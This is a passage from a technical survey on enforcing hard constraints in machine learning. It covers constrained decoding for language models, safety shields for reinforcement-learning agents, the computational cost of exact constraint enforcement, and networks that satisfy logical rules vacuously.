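Some applications run generated code before a programmer checks it. Li, Rahili and Zhao designed sLua for a video game in which a language model writes new character abilities during play. Their constrainer keeps a tree of small parsers, one for each way the program could continue, and fills in the variables and types that are valid at that point.

They proved that every completed script terminates and runs in the game without errors. No general method can establish this for an ordinary programming language, so they left out the features that make it difficult. sLua has no recursive function calls or data structures that grow, it limits how many times a loop can repeat, and its scripts affect the game only through a fixed set of functions.

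In 80 attempts to generate a set of related abilities, the constrained method succeeded more often than either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the same model without constraints. It failed only when the text never ended. However, when each method could retry after an error, Claude produced slightly more of the highest-rated sets, 38 compared with 33. Claude also judged the sets, which may have affected the ratings.

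### Guarantees in commercial products

Companies that sell access to language models now offer masks as a standard feature. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* promises that a model will "always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema", though the same guide notes that a model may refuse a request for safety reasons, which the developer's software can detect. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guarantees responses that follow the schema "through constrained decoding". Anthropic also applies masks to the instructions that its Claude models send to other software.

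These promises concern the format, but Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* also says the guarantee comes "without any impact to model performance". The research does not support that claim for masks in general. However, the studies above applied masks only to open models with at most 80 billion parameters, so they do not establish how much a mask affects Claude.

The schemas that companies can enforce are also limited. According to Amazon Web Services, its Bedrock service does not support recursive schemas, minimum and maximum values, or limits on string length. A developer can therefore require a car's "speed" field to contain a number, but the mask cannot keep that number below the speed limit. The developer's own software has to check it after the model has answered.

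## Shielding reinforcement-learning agents

Token-masking software can work out which texts remain possible after each token because only the decoder adds to the text. A reinforcement-learning agent, however, acts in an environment that also changes for other reasons. A robot that steps forward may slip, and a car that keeps its speed may meet a pedestrian. A shield therefore has to block some actions that break no rule at the time but could let the environment make a violation unavoidable later.

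Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in a state, such as a position on a map, and takes an action, such as "move north". It then enters a new state and receives a reward, a number that designers set high for results they want. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the states, actions and rewards, and the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action.

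A negative reward can discourage accidents, but only as a soft constraint. The agent learns to avoid a pit by falling into it, and may still risk a fall if the reward on the other side is large enough. A shield can keep the agent out of the pit from the first step of training.

### Constraints over time

Propositional logic describes a single moment. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for sequences of moments: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". "Never enter the pit" is written as G ¬pit, and "whenever the light is red, the car is stationary one step later" is written as G(red → X stationary).

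Shields mostly enforce safety properties, which are constraints that, if broken, are broken within a finite number of steps. For example, an agent breaks G ¬pit ("never enter the pit") as soon as it enters the pit, and nothing it does later can undo that. "Eventually reach the goal" is not a safety property, because after any number of steps the agent might still get there. Enforcing safety alone doesn't ensure progress, since an agent that never moves satisfies "never enter the pit" but doesn't reach the goal.

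A shield can also enforce progress if there is a deadline. "Recharge within ten minutes" is a safety property because a run violates it as soon as ten minutes pass without a recharge. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce such deadlines throughout training, even if the charger is on a moving vehicle. Their method compares the time left with the time the agent would need to reach the charger in the worst case, and corrects the agent's movement before the margin runs out. The guarantee assumes that the agent can move in any direction and that the designers know its top speed, the charger's top speed and the strongest possible disturbance.

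### Building a shield for a water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains its method with a hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to save energy, without knowing beforehand how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The 100-litre tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

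Software first translates the constraint into an automaton, similar to those used to match text patterns. The automaton tracks the valve's position and how recently it changed, and enters an error state if a run breaks the constraint.

The designers then write an abstract model of the tank. They need to specify limits on the flow rates, but not probabilities. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The model leaves out energy use because it does not affect safety.

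Combining the automaton with the model produces a safety game between the agent and the environment, with 602 states in this example. The environment can change the water level in any way the model permits, and the agent then opens or closes the valve. The agent loses if it ever breaks the constraint, so a winning strategy must satisfy the constraint whichever permitted changes the environment makes.

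Software solves the game by working backwards from the states in which the agent has lost. It adds to these every state from which the environment can force a loss, repeating until there are none left to add. The remaining states form the winning region. The shield allows an action only if it keeps the game in that region, however the environment responds.

Suppose the valve is closed and the tank holds 94 litres. Opening the valve would not overflow the tank immediately, but the valve would have to stay open for three seconds. With 2 litres a second flowing in and none flowing out, the level would reach 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve at any level above 93. If the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again, so when the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres.

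Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield is correct, which means the agent never breaks the constraint and always has at least one allowed action. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

Both proofs assume that the model is accurate. If the tank behaves in a way the model rules out, for example because it leaks, the game counts as won and the shield no longer blocks anything.

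### Restricting the choice or replacing the action

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before each choice. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) point out in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that a preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that can work with a restricted list. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, but the replacements may bias what the agent learns.

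The bias depends on how the designers score an action the shield has replaced. If they penalise it, the agent learns to avoid it, though not reliably. If they give it the reward the replacement earned, training does not teach the agent to avoid it. In both cases the shield has to stay active after training, just as networks trained with a CASPER layer still need that layer to satisfy their constraints.

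Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. They tested this on a 15-by-9 grid, where a robot had to visit two regions without hitting a wall or a moving opponent. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for unsafe suggestions found the best route. The other shielded agents settled on worse routes, although their shields were equally safe.

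Shielded agents learned faster in most of the experiments. A shielded simulated car learned to drive around a block without ever crashing, while the unshielded version was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank task, agents with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing and left the score unchanged.

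A learning algorithm that provably converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP with fewer actions. In general, the agent has to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. The resulting policy is the best one that the shield allows, which may earn less reward than the best policy overall.

### Ten slippery squares

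The shields described so far block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. For example, they would not let an agent beside a pit move forward at all if it might slip on every step. Probabilistic shields instead allow a chosen amount of risk.

Suppose an agent's task is to cross ten slippery squares beside a pit. The shield's model gives the agent a 2% chance of falling in on each square. Each square is followed by a dry ledge where the agent could stop permanently.

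One common design limits the risk of each action. Pranger and Könighofer's software, TempestPy, calculates that risk as the probability of a violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. Suppose an agent must take ten steps along a ledge, with a 2% chance of falling at each step. It could safely stop after any successful step, so each step has a calculated risk of only 2%, and a shield with a limit of 5% per action allows all ten. But an agent that tries to cross the whole ledge has an 18.3% chance of falling (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

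No single action exceeded its limit, but the shield has no memory, so it does not count the risk from earlier steps. A shield with a 5% limit for the whole run would stop the agent after two squares, since a third would raise the total risk to 5.9%. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a memoryless shield to keep the computation manageable.

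| Shield | Squares allowed | Chance of falling if the risk per square is 2% | Chance of falling if it is really 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk allowed | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| At most 5% for the whole run | 2 | 4.0% | 19.0% |
| At most 5% per action | 10 | 18.3% | 65.1% |

The last column shows what happens if the model is wrong. Both probabilistic shields allow the same number of squares as before, because their calculations still use 2%. Even the limit for the whole run is then exceeded by a wide margin.

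Pranger and Könighofer tested per-action limits on a slippery path beside lava, where the agent slipped with probability 0.1. With limits of 1% and 0.1%, agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. The model in this test was certain to be correct because the software generated it from the game's own definition. For most real environments, experts have to write the model by hand.

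### Why no shield for tolerated risk is perfect

When the tolerated risk is zero, a shield can guarantee safety without interfering with any safe policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is not always possible when the shield tolerates some risk over the whole run. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with only five states in which no shield can guarantee the limit without interfering with some safe policy.

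In their proof, a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a door that leads to a pit. The robot's probability of falling must not exceed 50%. Under a policy of taking the pit door in the left room and the safe door in the right room, the robot falls half the time, which is within the limit. The reverse policy is equally safe, but a robot that takes the pit door in both rooms always falls.

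Suppose the robot is in the left room and chooses the pit door. The shield has a record of this run but not of what the robot would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the door, it interferes with a policy that takes the pit door only in the left room, which is safe overall. If it allows the door, it has to block the pit door in the right room, and that interferes with the reverse policy, which is also safe.

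Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes the safest possible behaviour in whatever the run did not reach. It never blocks a safe policy, but in this example it would allow both pit doors. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour, so it guarantees the limit but blocks both doors. A saturated shield also guarantees the limit, but allowing any further policy would break that guarantee. Here it could allow one pit door but not both.

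One method approximates saturated shields using records of an agent's choices. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and adds one recorded choice at a time. It keeps each addition only if even the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow stays within the safety limit. The method can also run while the agent is in use, but it must update the shield only between runs, because updates during a run can let unsafe policies through.

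The table shows results for agents trained only for reward. Each cell gives the probability of a bad outcome, followed by the share of actions the shield allowed.

| Shield | Power management, limit 5% | Drone delivery, limit 20% | Larger drone task, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 24.0% | 91.2% |
| Safest actions only | 0%, 77.1% | 0%, 20.7% | 0%, 16.0% |
| Limit on the risk each action adds | 47.9%, 100% | 24.0%, 100% | 13.9%, 91.5% |
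| Built from records | 5.0%, 84.8% | 20.0%, 65.6% | 20.0%, 74.3% |

The limit on each action had no effect on two of the tasks but worked well on the third. The shield built from records used almost exactly the risk it was allowed. It needed its memory of earlier steps on the larger drone task, where a version without memory allowed no more than the strictest shield did. All these guarantees require complete knowledge of the MDP's probabilities.

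### Estimating the probabilities from data

Engineers rarely know those probabilities, but they can estimate them. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give each probability a range instead of a single value and build a shield that is safe even for the worst values in those ranges.

Suppose engineers test the slippery squares 100 times and the agent slips twice. The best single estimate of the slip probability is 2%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7.0%. With a risk limit of 5% for the whole run, a robust shield would not let the agent cross any slippery squares. If the agent slips 20 times in 1,000 tests, the upper end falls to about 3.1%, and the agent may cross one. It may cross a second only if the upper end is no higher than about 2.5%. When many probabilities are unknown, each interval has to be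 wider so that all of them are likely to contain the true values.

The shield enforces the limit through a budget for the remaining risk. If the risk per square is 2%, a budget of 5% shrinks to 3.1% after the first square and 1.1% after the second, which is too little for a third. Before each step, the agent divides the budget among the possible next states, and the worst-case average of these shares must not exceed the remaining budget.

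Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows is safe for all values in the ranges. They also prove that, under further conditions, the shield reduces reward by at most a small amount compared with any policy that is safe in this sense. These results are consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because the agent supplies information that their shields lack. In the two-room example, the robot would have to assign its budget to one of the rooms before the coin toss.

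The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, 95% in the experiments. It requires a finite set of safety-relevant states and samples of every action in each state. The researchers took these samples from a simulator. The guarantee also requires knowing either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have, because sampling alone cannot rule out a transition that has never been observed.

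They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with coloured bombs and Pac-Man, using 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shields met the required safety level. Shields based on the best single estimates often missed it with small or moderate samples, though they often earned high rewards. The robust shields earned less when data were scarce, and on a slippery version of Pac-Man, none could be built from very small samples. With more data, their rewards approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities.

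Collecting the data during training is harder. Brorholt and colleagues study agents that know which transitions are possible but have to estimate the probabilities as they learn. If an action's risk is estimated to be between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action because the risk could be too high. The agent then never gathers the data that could show the action is safe. An optimistic shield assumes the risk is 10% and allows the action, so the agent gets more data but may exceed the risk limit.

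### Learning the shield along with the task

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies together, a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy only to stay safe. At each step, the shield estimates the risk of taking the task policy's action and following the backup policy from then on. If that risk is below the limit for the step, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The risk for the whole run is provably at most 5% if the step limits add up to at most 5%, the risk estimates are correct, and the backup policy meets the overall limit from the starting states.

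Dividing the 5% equally over ten steps would leave 0.5% for each, which would forbid every slippery square. Goodall and Belardinelli consider equal shares too cautious in general. Their alternative subtracts only each step's immediate risk from the total and carries the rest forward.

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how they obtain the risk estimates:

- The exact mode uses known transition probabilities, and its guarantee holds from the start of training.
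- The model-based mode estimates the probabilities from experience. Its guarantee holds with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
- The model-free mode estimates the risk directly, without modelling the environment. Its guarantee applies to the policy that training eventually converges to, so it does not rule out accidents along the way.

The model-based guarantee can require an enormous amount of experience. The required number of visits to each state and action grows with (H/ε)², where H is the number of steps within which danger must appear and ε is the permitted error in the risk. For H = 10 and ε = 0.005, that factor is four million, and the full bound also multiplies it by the number of states. Both learning modes depend on there being an H such that, if an action is too risky, enough of that risk materialises within H steps.

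In small environments, both learning modes reached the required safety level in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in the larger of these environments. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG's exact mode with ProbShield, which divides risk among the possible next states. RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on a grid with coloured bombs. They attribute this to ProbShield's larger set of choices, which makes learning harder. RECREG's measured safety was slightly below the requirement on one task, at 95.1% instead of 96%, and ProbShield's was slightly below on another. Both shortfalls were within sampling error.

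RECREG was then applied to Seaquest, where Alshiekh and colleagues had read the submarine's depth, oxygen and passengers directly from the simulator. The RECREG agent instead learned its own model of the game from observations. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG scored higher than the competing methods and had a low but nonzero violation rate. In such large environments, its guarantee depends on how accurate the learned model is.

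Another way to look further ahead is to shield whole manoeuvres instead of single steps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate the probability that every step of a manoeuvre will be safe. For crossing all ten slippery squares, the correct estimate would be 81.7%. The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each manoeuvre by this estimate and rescales the results, as a semantic probabilistic layer does for permitted assignments.

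This makes dangerous manoeuvres less likely but does not set a limit on the risk. If the agent has no preference between crossing the squares and taking a completely safe detour, the shield lowers the probability of crossing only from 50% to 45%.

The method nevertheless prevented most violations in a simulated town that had a forbidden zone and, at school time, pedestrians on the shortest route. When the agent learned the estimates during training, it committed 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent with the same manoeuvres and 83% fewer than an agent trained to keep its violations below a set level. With estimates learned beforehand, the agent committed almost no violations and still found the best route. Ascari and colleagues assumed that the safety rules were correct and that the sensors made no errors.

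## The computational cost of exact enforcement

Many of the guarantees described so far depend on an exact calculation. A conditioning layer requires the total probability of all permitted assignments, exact sampling from a language model requires the probability that an unfinished text will become a permitted one, and a shield requires solving a game. These calculations can be impractically slow, even when a program can quickly check whether an output satisfies the constraint.

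### Checking, finding and counting

A program checks an assignment by putting its values into the formula and evaluating each clause in turn. Finding a satisfying assignment can take far longer. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds.

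NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Satisfiability, the question of whether a formula has any satisfying assignment, is among the hardest problems in NP, because a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) counts tens of thousands of problems that are equivalent in this way, including colouring a map with three colours. Problems at least this hard are called NP-hard.

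As of early December 2026, nobody had determined whether these problems can be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists expect that they can't. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that they can't at 96%, down from 97% before OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the stronger conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Counting the solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since a nonzero count means that one exists. The probability of satisfying a constraint is a weighted model count, which includes ordinary counting as a special case. If all *n* outputs are 0.5, every assignment has probability 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the probability of satisfying the constraint by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying assignments.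 Weighted model counting is therefore #P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in #P.

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. A valid ranking of 20 kinds of sushi is easy to write down, but there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. The probability that a network's independent outputs form a valid ranking is a sum over all these rankings. Each term is the probability that all outputs are false, multiplied by the odds, p / (1 − p), of each output the ranking makes true. Factoring out the shared probability leaves the permanent of the table of odds, which *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) uses to explain #P. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing permanents is as hard as any problem in #P.

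The smallest known circuits of additions and multiplications for an *n*-by-*n* permanent have about 2ⁿ operations, or about a million for a ranking of 20 kinds of sushi. In November 2026 Anthropic proved that the size must grow faster than any polynomial in *n*, and OpenAI published a proof of a slightly weaker bound the same day. Constraint compilers produce circuits of this kind, so none of them can keep the circuits for long rankings small. The proofs leave open whether a program that also uses other operations could compute the permanent quickly.

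### Compiling "exactly one of three"

Knowledge compilation does much of the computation in advance. Software converts the formula into a circuit once, and each later evaluation takes time proportional to the circuit's size. Training evaluates the same constraint thousands of times, so even a slow compilation can be worthwhile.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the method with the constraint that exactly one of three variables is true. If the variables are the lamps of a traffic light, the formula is

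(red ∨ amber ∨ green) ∧ (¬red ∨ ¬amber) ∧ (¬red ∨ ¬green) ∧ (¬amber ∨ ¬green)

Suppose the network outputs 0.5 for red, 0.3 for amber and 0.4 for green. The four clauses have probabilities of 0.79, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.88. Multiplying them gives 0.473, which is wrong because the clauses share variables and so are not independent. The compiler rewrites the formula as

(red ∧ ¬amber ∧ ¬green) ∨ (¬red ∧ amber ∧ ¬green) ∨ (¬red ∧ ¬amber ∧ green)

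This version is decomposable, which means that the parts of each "and" have no variables in common, so their probabilities can be multiplied. It is also deterministic, which means that no two parts of an "or" can be true together, so their probabilities can be added. The software can now replace every "and" with multiplication and every "or" with addition:

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.21 + 0.09 + 0.14 = 0.44

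A second pass through the circuit, from top to bottom, gives the gradient for every output. The constraint holds with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 if red is lit, and 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46 if red is unlit. The gradient for red is the difference, −0.04, so training on this constraint would slightly lower the red output, even though red is the lamp most likely to be lit.

Writing out every satisfying assignment is impractical for larger constraints. Circuits stay small by reusing intermediate results. For example, a circuit for "exactly one" can go through the labels in order, tracking only the probability that none has been true so far and the probability that exactly one has. With 1,000 labels, this takes about 3,000 multiplications, compared with about a million for writing out every satisfying assignment.

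### How structure determines the cost

Other constraints have no such shortcut, and Marra and colleagues note that a circuit's size can grow exponentially. One way to predict the cost is to find the treewidth of a graph that has a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. Treewidth measures how far the graph is from being a tree. A chain, in which each variable shares clauses only with its neighbours, has treewidth 1. If every pair of *n* variables shares a clause, the treewidth is *n* − 1.

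Compilation is efficient for any family of constraints whose treewidth stays below a fixed limit. Some constraints with high treewidth also have small circuits. For example, "exactly one" has a small circuit even though its clauses link every pair of labels, which makes the treewidth as high as it can be.

Konathala and colleagues proved a similar bound for CASPER, which corrects variables in a fixed order. Its preparatory step takes time at most proportional to

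(r + n) × k^(w + 1)

where *r* is the number of clauses, *n* the number of variables and *k* the largest number of values a variable can have. The exponent contains the conflict width *w*, which is the largest number of earlier variables that any variable has to be checked against, including links that arise during compilation. For yes-or-no variables, the last factor is 8 when *w* is 2 and about two billion when *w* is 30. Doubling the number of variables only doubles the cost if the clauses double too and *w* stays the same.

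The order of the variables affects *w*. Suppose 20 hazards each require the car to stop. If "stop" comes last, the layer checks it against 20 earlier variables, and the factor is about two million. If "stop" comes first, the layer checks each hazard only against "stop", and the factor is 4. But a layer that sets "stop" first can accept "go" and then satisfy the rule by marking a detected pedestrian as absent. The bound is a worst case, and rules this simple compile easily in either order. With more interdependent rules, engineers may have to choose between an order that keeps computation manageable and one that is safe.

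### Where exact methods run out of time

Konathala and colleagues measured computing time by having networks add up *n* handwritten digits. They stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example. The table gives the time in seconds for one pass through the training data.

| Method | 2 digits | 16 digits | 256 digits | 1,024 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (exact) | 58.4 | timeout | timeout | timeout |
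| CCN+ (exact) | 26.9 | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| Conditioning layer (exact) | 4.1 | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| CASPER (exact) | 1.5 | 5.9 | 62.3 | 240.3 |
| Scallop (best proofs only) | 3,100 | 3,400 | timeout | timeout |
| A-NeSI (learned surrogate) | 11.8 | 24.7 | 232.3 | 995.8 |
| CTSketch (compressed tables) | 0.62 | 4.2 | 60.9 | 239.2 |

CASPER is exact in a different sense from DeepProbLog and the conditioning layer. It guarantees that its output satisfies the constraint but never computes the probability of satisfaction, so it avoids the count. Scallop's times are also hard to compare because it ran on a CPU rather than a GPU.

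A program that keeps a probability for each running total can add 16 digits exactly in moments, because the 10¹⁶ combinations of digits have only 145 possible totals. The timeouts therefore reflect both the difficulty of the problem and the way general-purpose methods represent it. A better representation let DeepSoftLog add two 100-digit numbers with exact inference, using a hand-written procedure that passes only the carry from one digit to the next. That procedure does not apply to a long list of single digits, where DeepSoftLog timed out beyond 16.

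Results on the route-finding maps show the same sensitivity. DeepProbLog and the conditioning layer timed out even on 12×12 maps, where CCN+ finished and found the optimal route in 74.2% of cases. Yet Ahmed and colleagues had already run the conditioning layer on maps of that size, so the timeouts must be due in part to the time limit and the encoding of the path constraint. Marra and colleagues warn against concluding from such difficulties that symbolic methods in general cannot scale.

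### Approximating the gradient

Training uses gradients, which give the direction in which to change the outputs. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) proved in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* that computing a gradient exactly is in general as hard as computing an exact probability. This is because each gradient is the difference between two weighted model counts, as in the calculation for the red lamp. Even estimating a gradient to within a chosen percentage, with a chosen level of confidence, is NP-hard.

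The error is measured as a percentage because absolute error can be misleading when a constraint is very unlikely to hold. The true gradient of the constraint's probability is then close to zero, so an estimator that always returns zero has a tiny absolute error but gives the network nothing to learn from.

The obvious way to estimate the probability that the constraints are satisfied is to sample assignments from the network's outputs and check each one. Each check takes little computation, but the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to that probability. If every output is near 0.5, as in an untrained network, fewer than one sample in 440,000 will satisfy the ROAD-R constraints.

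Maene and colleagues compared estimated gradients with exact ones on the ROAD-R formula and on harder formulas from an annual model-counting competition. In their comparison, a score of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Method | ROAD-R | 2023 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only satisfying assignments (WeightME) | 0.955 | 0.821 |
| Product operators | 0.918 | 0.537 |
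| 100 best partial solutions | 0.691 | timeout |
| Gödel operators | 0.191 | 0.103 |
| Sampling any assignments | 0.006 | 0.000 |

Ordinary sampling drew 10,000 assignments each time, and usually none of them would be permitted. The product operators, which logic tensor networks also use, did well on ROAD-R with very little computation. They treat the clauses as independent, and this assumption hurt their results more on the competition formulas.

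Sampling becomes reliable later in training. As a network grows more confident, most of the probability concentrates on one solution, and Maene and colleagues proved that a polynomial number of samples is then enough. When a network learned to add four-digit numbers from images, sampled gradients became accurate after about 700 training steps, but those steps used exact gradients. In the worst case, sampling works only once the network is right about all but a fixed number of variables, however many there are. A network that relies on sampling from the start may therefore never reach that point.

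Maene and colleagues' estimator, WeightME, avoids this by sampling only satisfying assignments. The number of samples it needs doesn't grow with the size of the formula, provided that the constraint shifts the probability of the variable in question by some minimum amount. However, drawing each sample requires a satisfiability solver, and satisfiability is NP-hard.

Approximation did not always save time either. None of the solver-based approximations fully matched the speed of d4, an exact compiler, although the researchers had selected formulas that exact solvers could handle. When they used the fast approximations to train on 33 of the easier formulas, each with fewer than 1,000 variables, none of the methods consistently made the formulas likely to hold.

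### Texts and sequences of actions

For a language model, the sum runs over every possible continuation of the text, and even a trivial constraint can make it intractable. Suppose a model writes *n* random bits, followed by a 1 if those bits satisfy a certain formula and a 0 if they don't. Evaluating a formula is easy, so a modest network can do this. If the constraint is that the text must end in 1, the probability of meeting it is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. A method that could compute such probabilities efficiently for every model could therefore solve every problem in #P efficiently.

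A token mask avoids the problem because it only requires checking whether some permitted continuation exists. This depends on the grammar and not on the model's probabilities, and a parser can check it quickly for a context-free grammar. Ignoring the probabilities causes the distortion described earlier. Ctrl-G, which Konathala and colleagues cite as a counterpart of hard output layers for text, trains a simpler model to imitate the language model and computes the sum exactly for the simpler model. How well this corrects the distortion depends on how closely the simpler model imitates the language model.

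Shields are limited instead by the size of the safety game, because solving it takes time roughly proportional to that size. The water tank's 602 states were easy to handle, but a model with ten quantities that each take ten values has ten billion states, and translating the constraint into an automaton can multiply that number enormously.

Suppose a door may open only for a five-bit code that has appeared earlier in a log. There are 2⁵ = 32 codes, and any set of them may have appeared, so an automaton that tracks the log needs 2³², or about 4.3 billion, states. With six-bit codes it needs 2⁶⁴. The number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the code, while the formula stays short. For five-bit codes, a controller could store the same information in 32 bits of memory, but a program that lists the states individually has to go through all 4.3 billion.

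In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that building a controller from a formula in linear temporal logic takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. This limit is proven outright, unlike the hardness of NP-complete problems, which depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP. Designers can still build shields for many short safety constraints, because the worst case arises only with formulas that require the controller to have a lot of memory.

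### What each shortcut gives up

A hard output layer that checks each candidate exactly will never return a violating assignment, even if it estimates the total probability poorly. A poor estimate will only make the probabilities it reports wrong. The layer still has to find a permitted candidate, however, and a method that considers only the network's own prediction has to decline to answer when that prediction violates the constraints.

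Approximate counting bounds the error, but the bound is not certain to hold. One common technique uses random hash functions to divide the assignments into cells, counts the solutions in one cell and scales up the result. The number of calls to a satisfiability solver grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, but a single call can be slow.

Scallop keeps only the most probable proofs, or ways of satisfying the constraint. This gives a lower bound on the probability that the constraint holds, but the gradient can have the wrong sign. In the traffic-light example, the most probable proof is "red alone", with a probability of 0.21. Its gradient for red is +0.42, while the true gradient is −0.04. With two of the three proofs, the gradient is still positive, at +0.14.

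In *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (AIhub, 2026), Lucile Dierckx, Alexandre Dubray and Siegfried Nijssen address this problem by building a second circuit from the violating assignments the compiler has found. If the compiler has found "red alone" and also ruled out red and green together, which has probability 0.20, the true value must lie between 0.21 and 0.80. Together, the two circuits limit the error in the gradient, though the gradient's direction may still be wrong when the bounds are loose. The extra circuit added almost no running time. The researchers tested the method on Bayesian networks (graphs of linked probabilities) but have not yet tested it in a complete system with a neural network.

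A time limit offers a similar compromise. *DPNL* (2026) describes an exact search that fixes one variable at a time, and an approximate version that stops after a set time for each training example.

Learned surrogates have no bound on their error for new inputs. A-NeSI, for example, gains speed by training a second network to predict the weighted model count. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) instead compresses the calculation with tensor trains, which represent a large table as a chain of small ones. Its estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than those of earlier methods across six tasks, and training benefited most where the parts of the constraint depended closely on one another.

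Restricting the constraint language preserves exactness but makes some rules impossible to write. Li and colleagues required programs in sLua, a scripting language for video games, to declare types before the expressions that use them. Parsing time is proportional to the number of parsers the decoder must keep open, and early declarations rule out most of the alternatives. Temporal logic has a comparable fragment called GR(1), which covers constraints of the form "if the environment keeps satisfying certain conditions, the system keeps satisfying certain others". Software can synthesise a controller from GR(1) constraints in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

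## Meeting a constraint while defeating its purpose

A system can enforce a constraint exactly and still not achieve what the constraint's author intended, because most formulas permit some outputs that nobody wanted. CASPER's valid but inefficient routes are a mild example. This problem is separate from wrongly grounded symbols, since it can occur even when every symbol refers to the right thing.

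### Rules that hold because their condition never does

On unlabelled images, semantic loss can teach the car's network either to stop or to miss pedestrians. This is because the probability of satisfying the constraint rises at a rate of 0.82 with the predicted probability of "stop" and falls at a rate of 0.54 with the predicted probability of "pedestrian".

The starting values influence which of these happens. A network first computes an unbounded number for each output, called a logit, and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, which makes outputs near either end hard to move. For a rule "if P then Q" with independent outputs p and q, semantic loss pushes the logit of Q up and the logit of P down in the ratio

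q : (1 − p)

If we leave out the red light, the car has p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, so the push towards stopping is twice as strong as the push towards failing to detect the pedestrian. If the stop output q were 0.1, the push towards failing to detect the pedestrian would be twice as strong as the push towards stopping, and at 0.01 it would be 20 times as strong.

A network that has never seen a label for Q is likely to start with q near 0. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, tested this situation with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from every 6 in the training data and gave the network a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees, it is a 6. The network trained with semantic loss learned not to classify the rotated images as nines. It satisfied the rule on 97.0% of the test sixes but recognised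 none of them.

Their remedy rewrites the rule as "not P, or Q" and gives each half a penalty that is zero when that half holds. The total penalty is a weighted sum of the two, and training adjusts the weights together with the network. Early in training, this pushes the network at least somewhat toward satisfying each half. The method also replaces the hand-chosen weight of semantic loss with one that grows as the constraint's average penalty falls. The resulting network classified 98.8% of all digits correctly, about as many as a network trained with every label.

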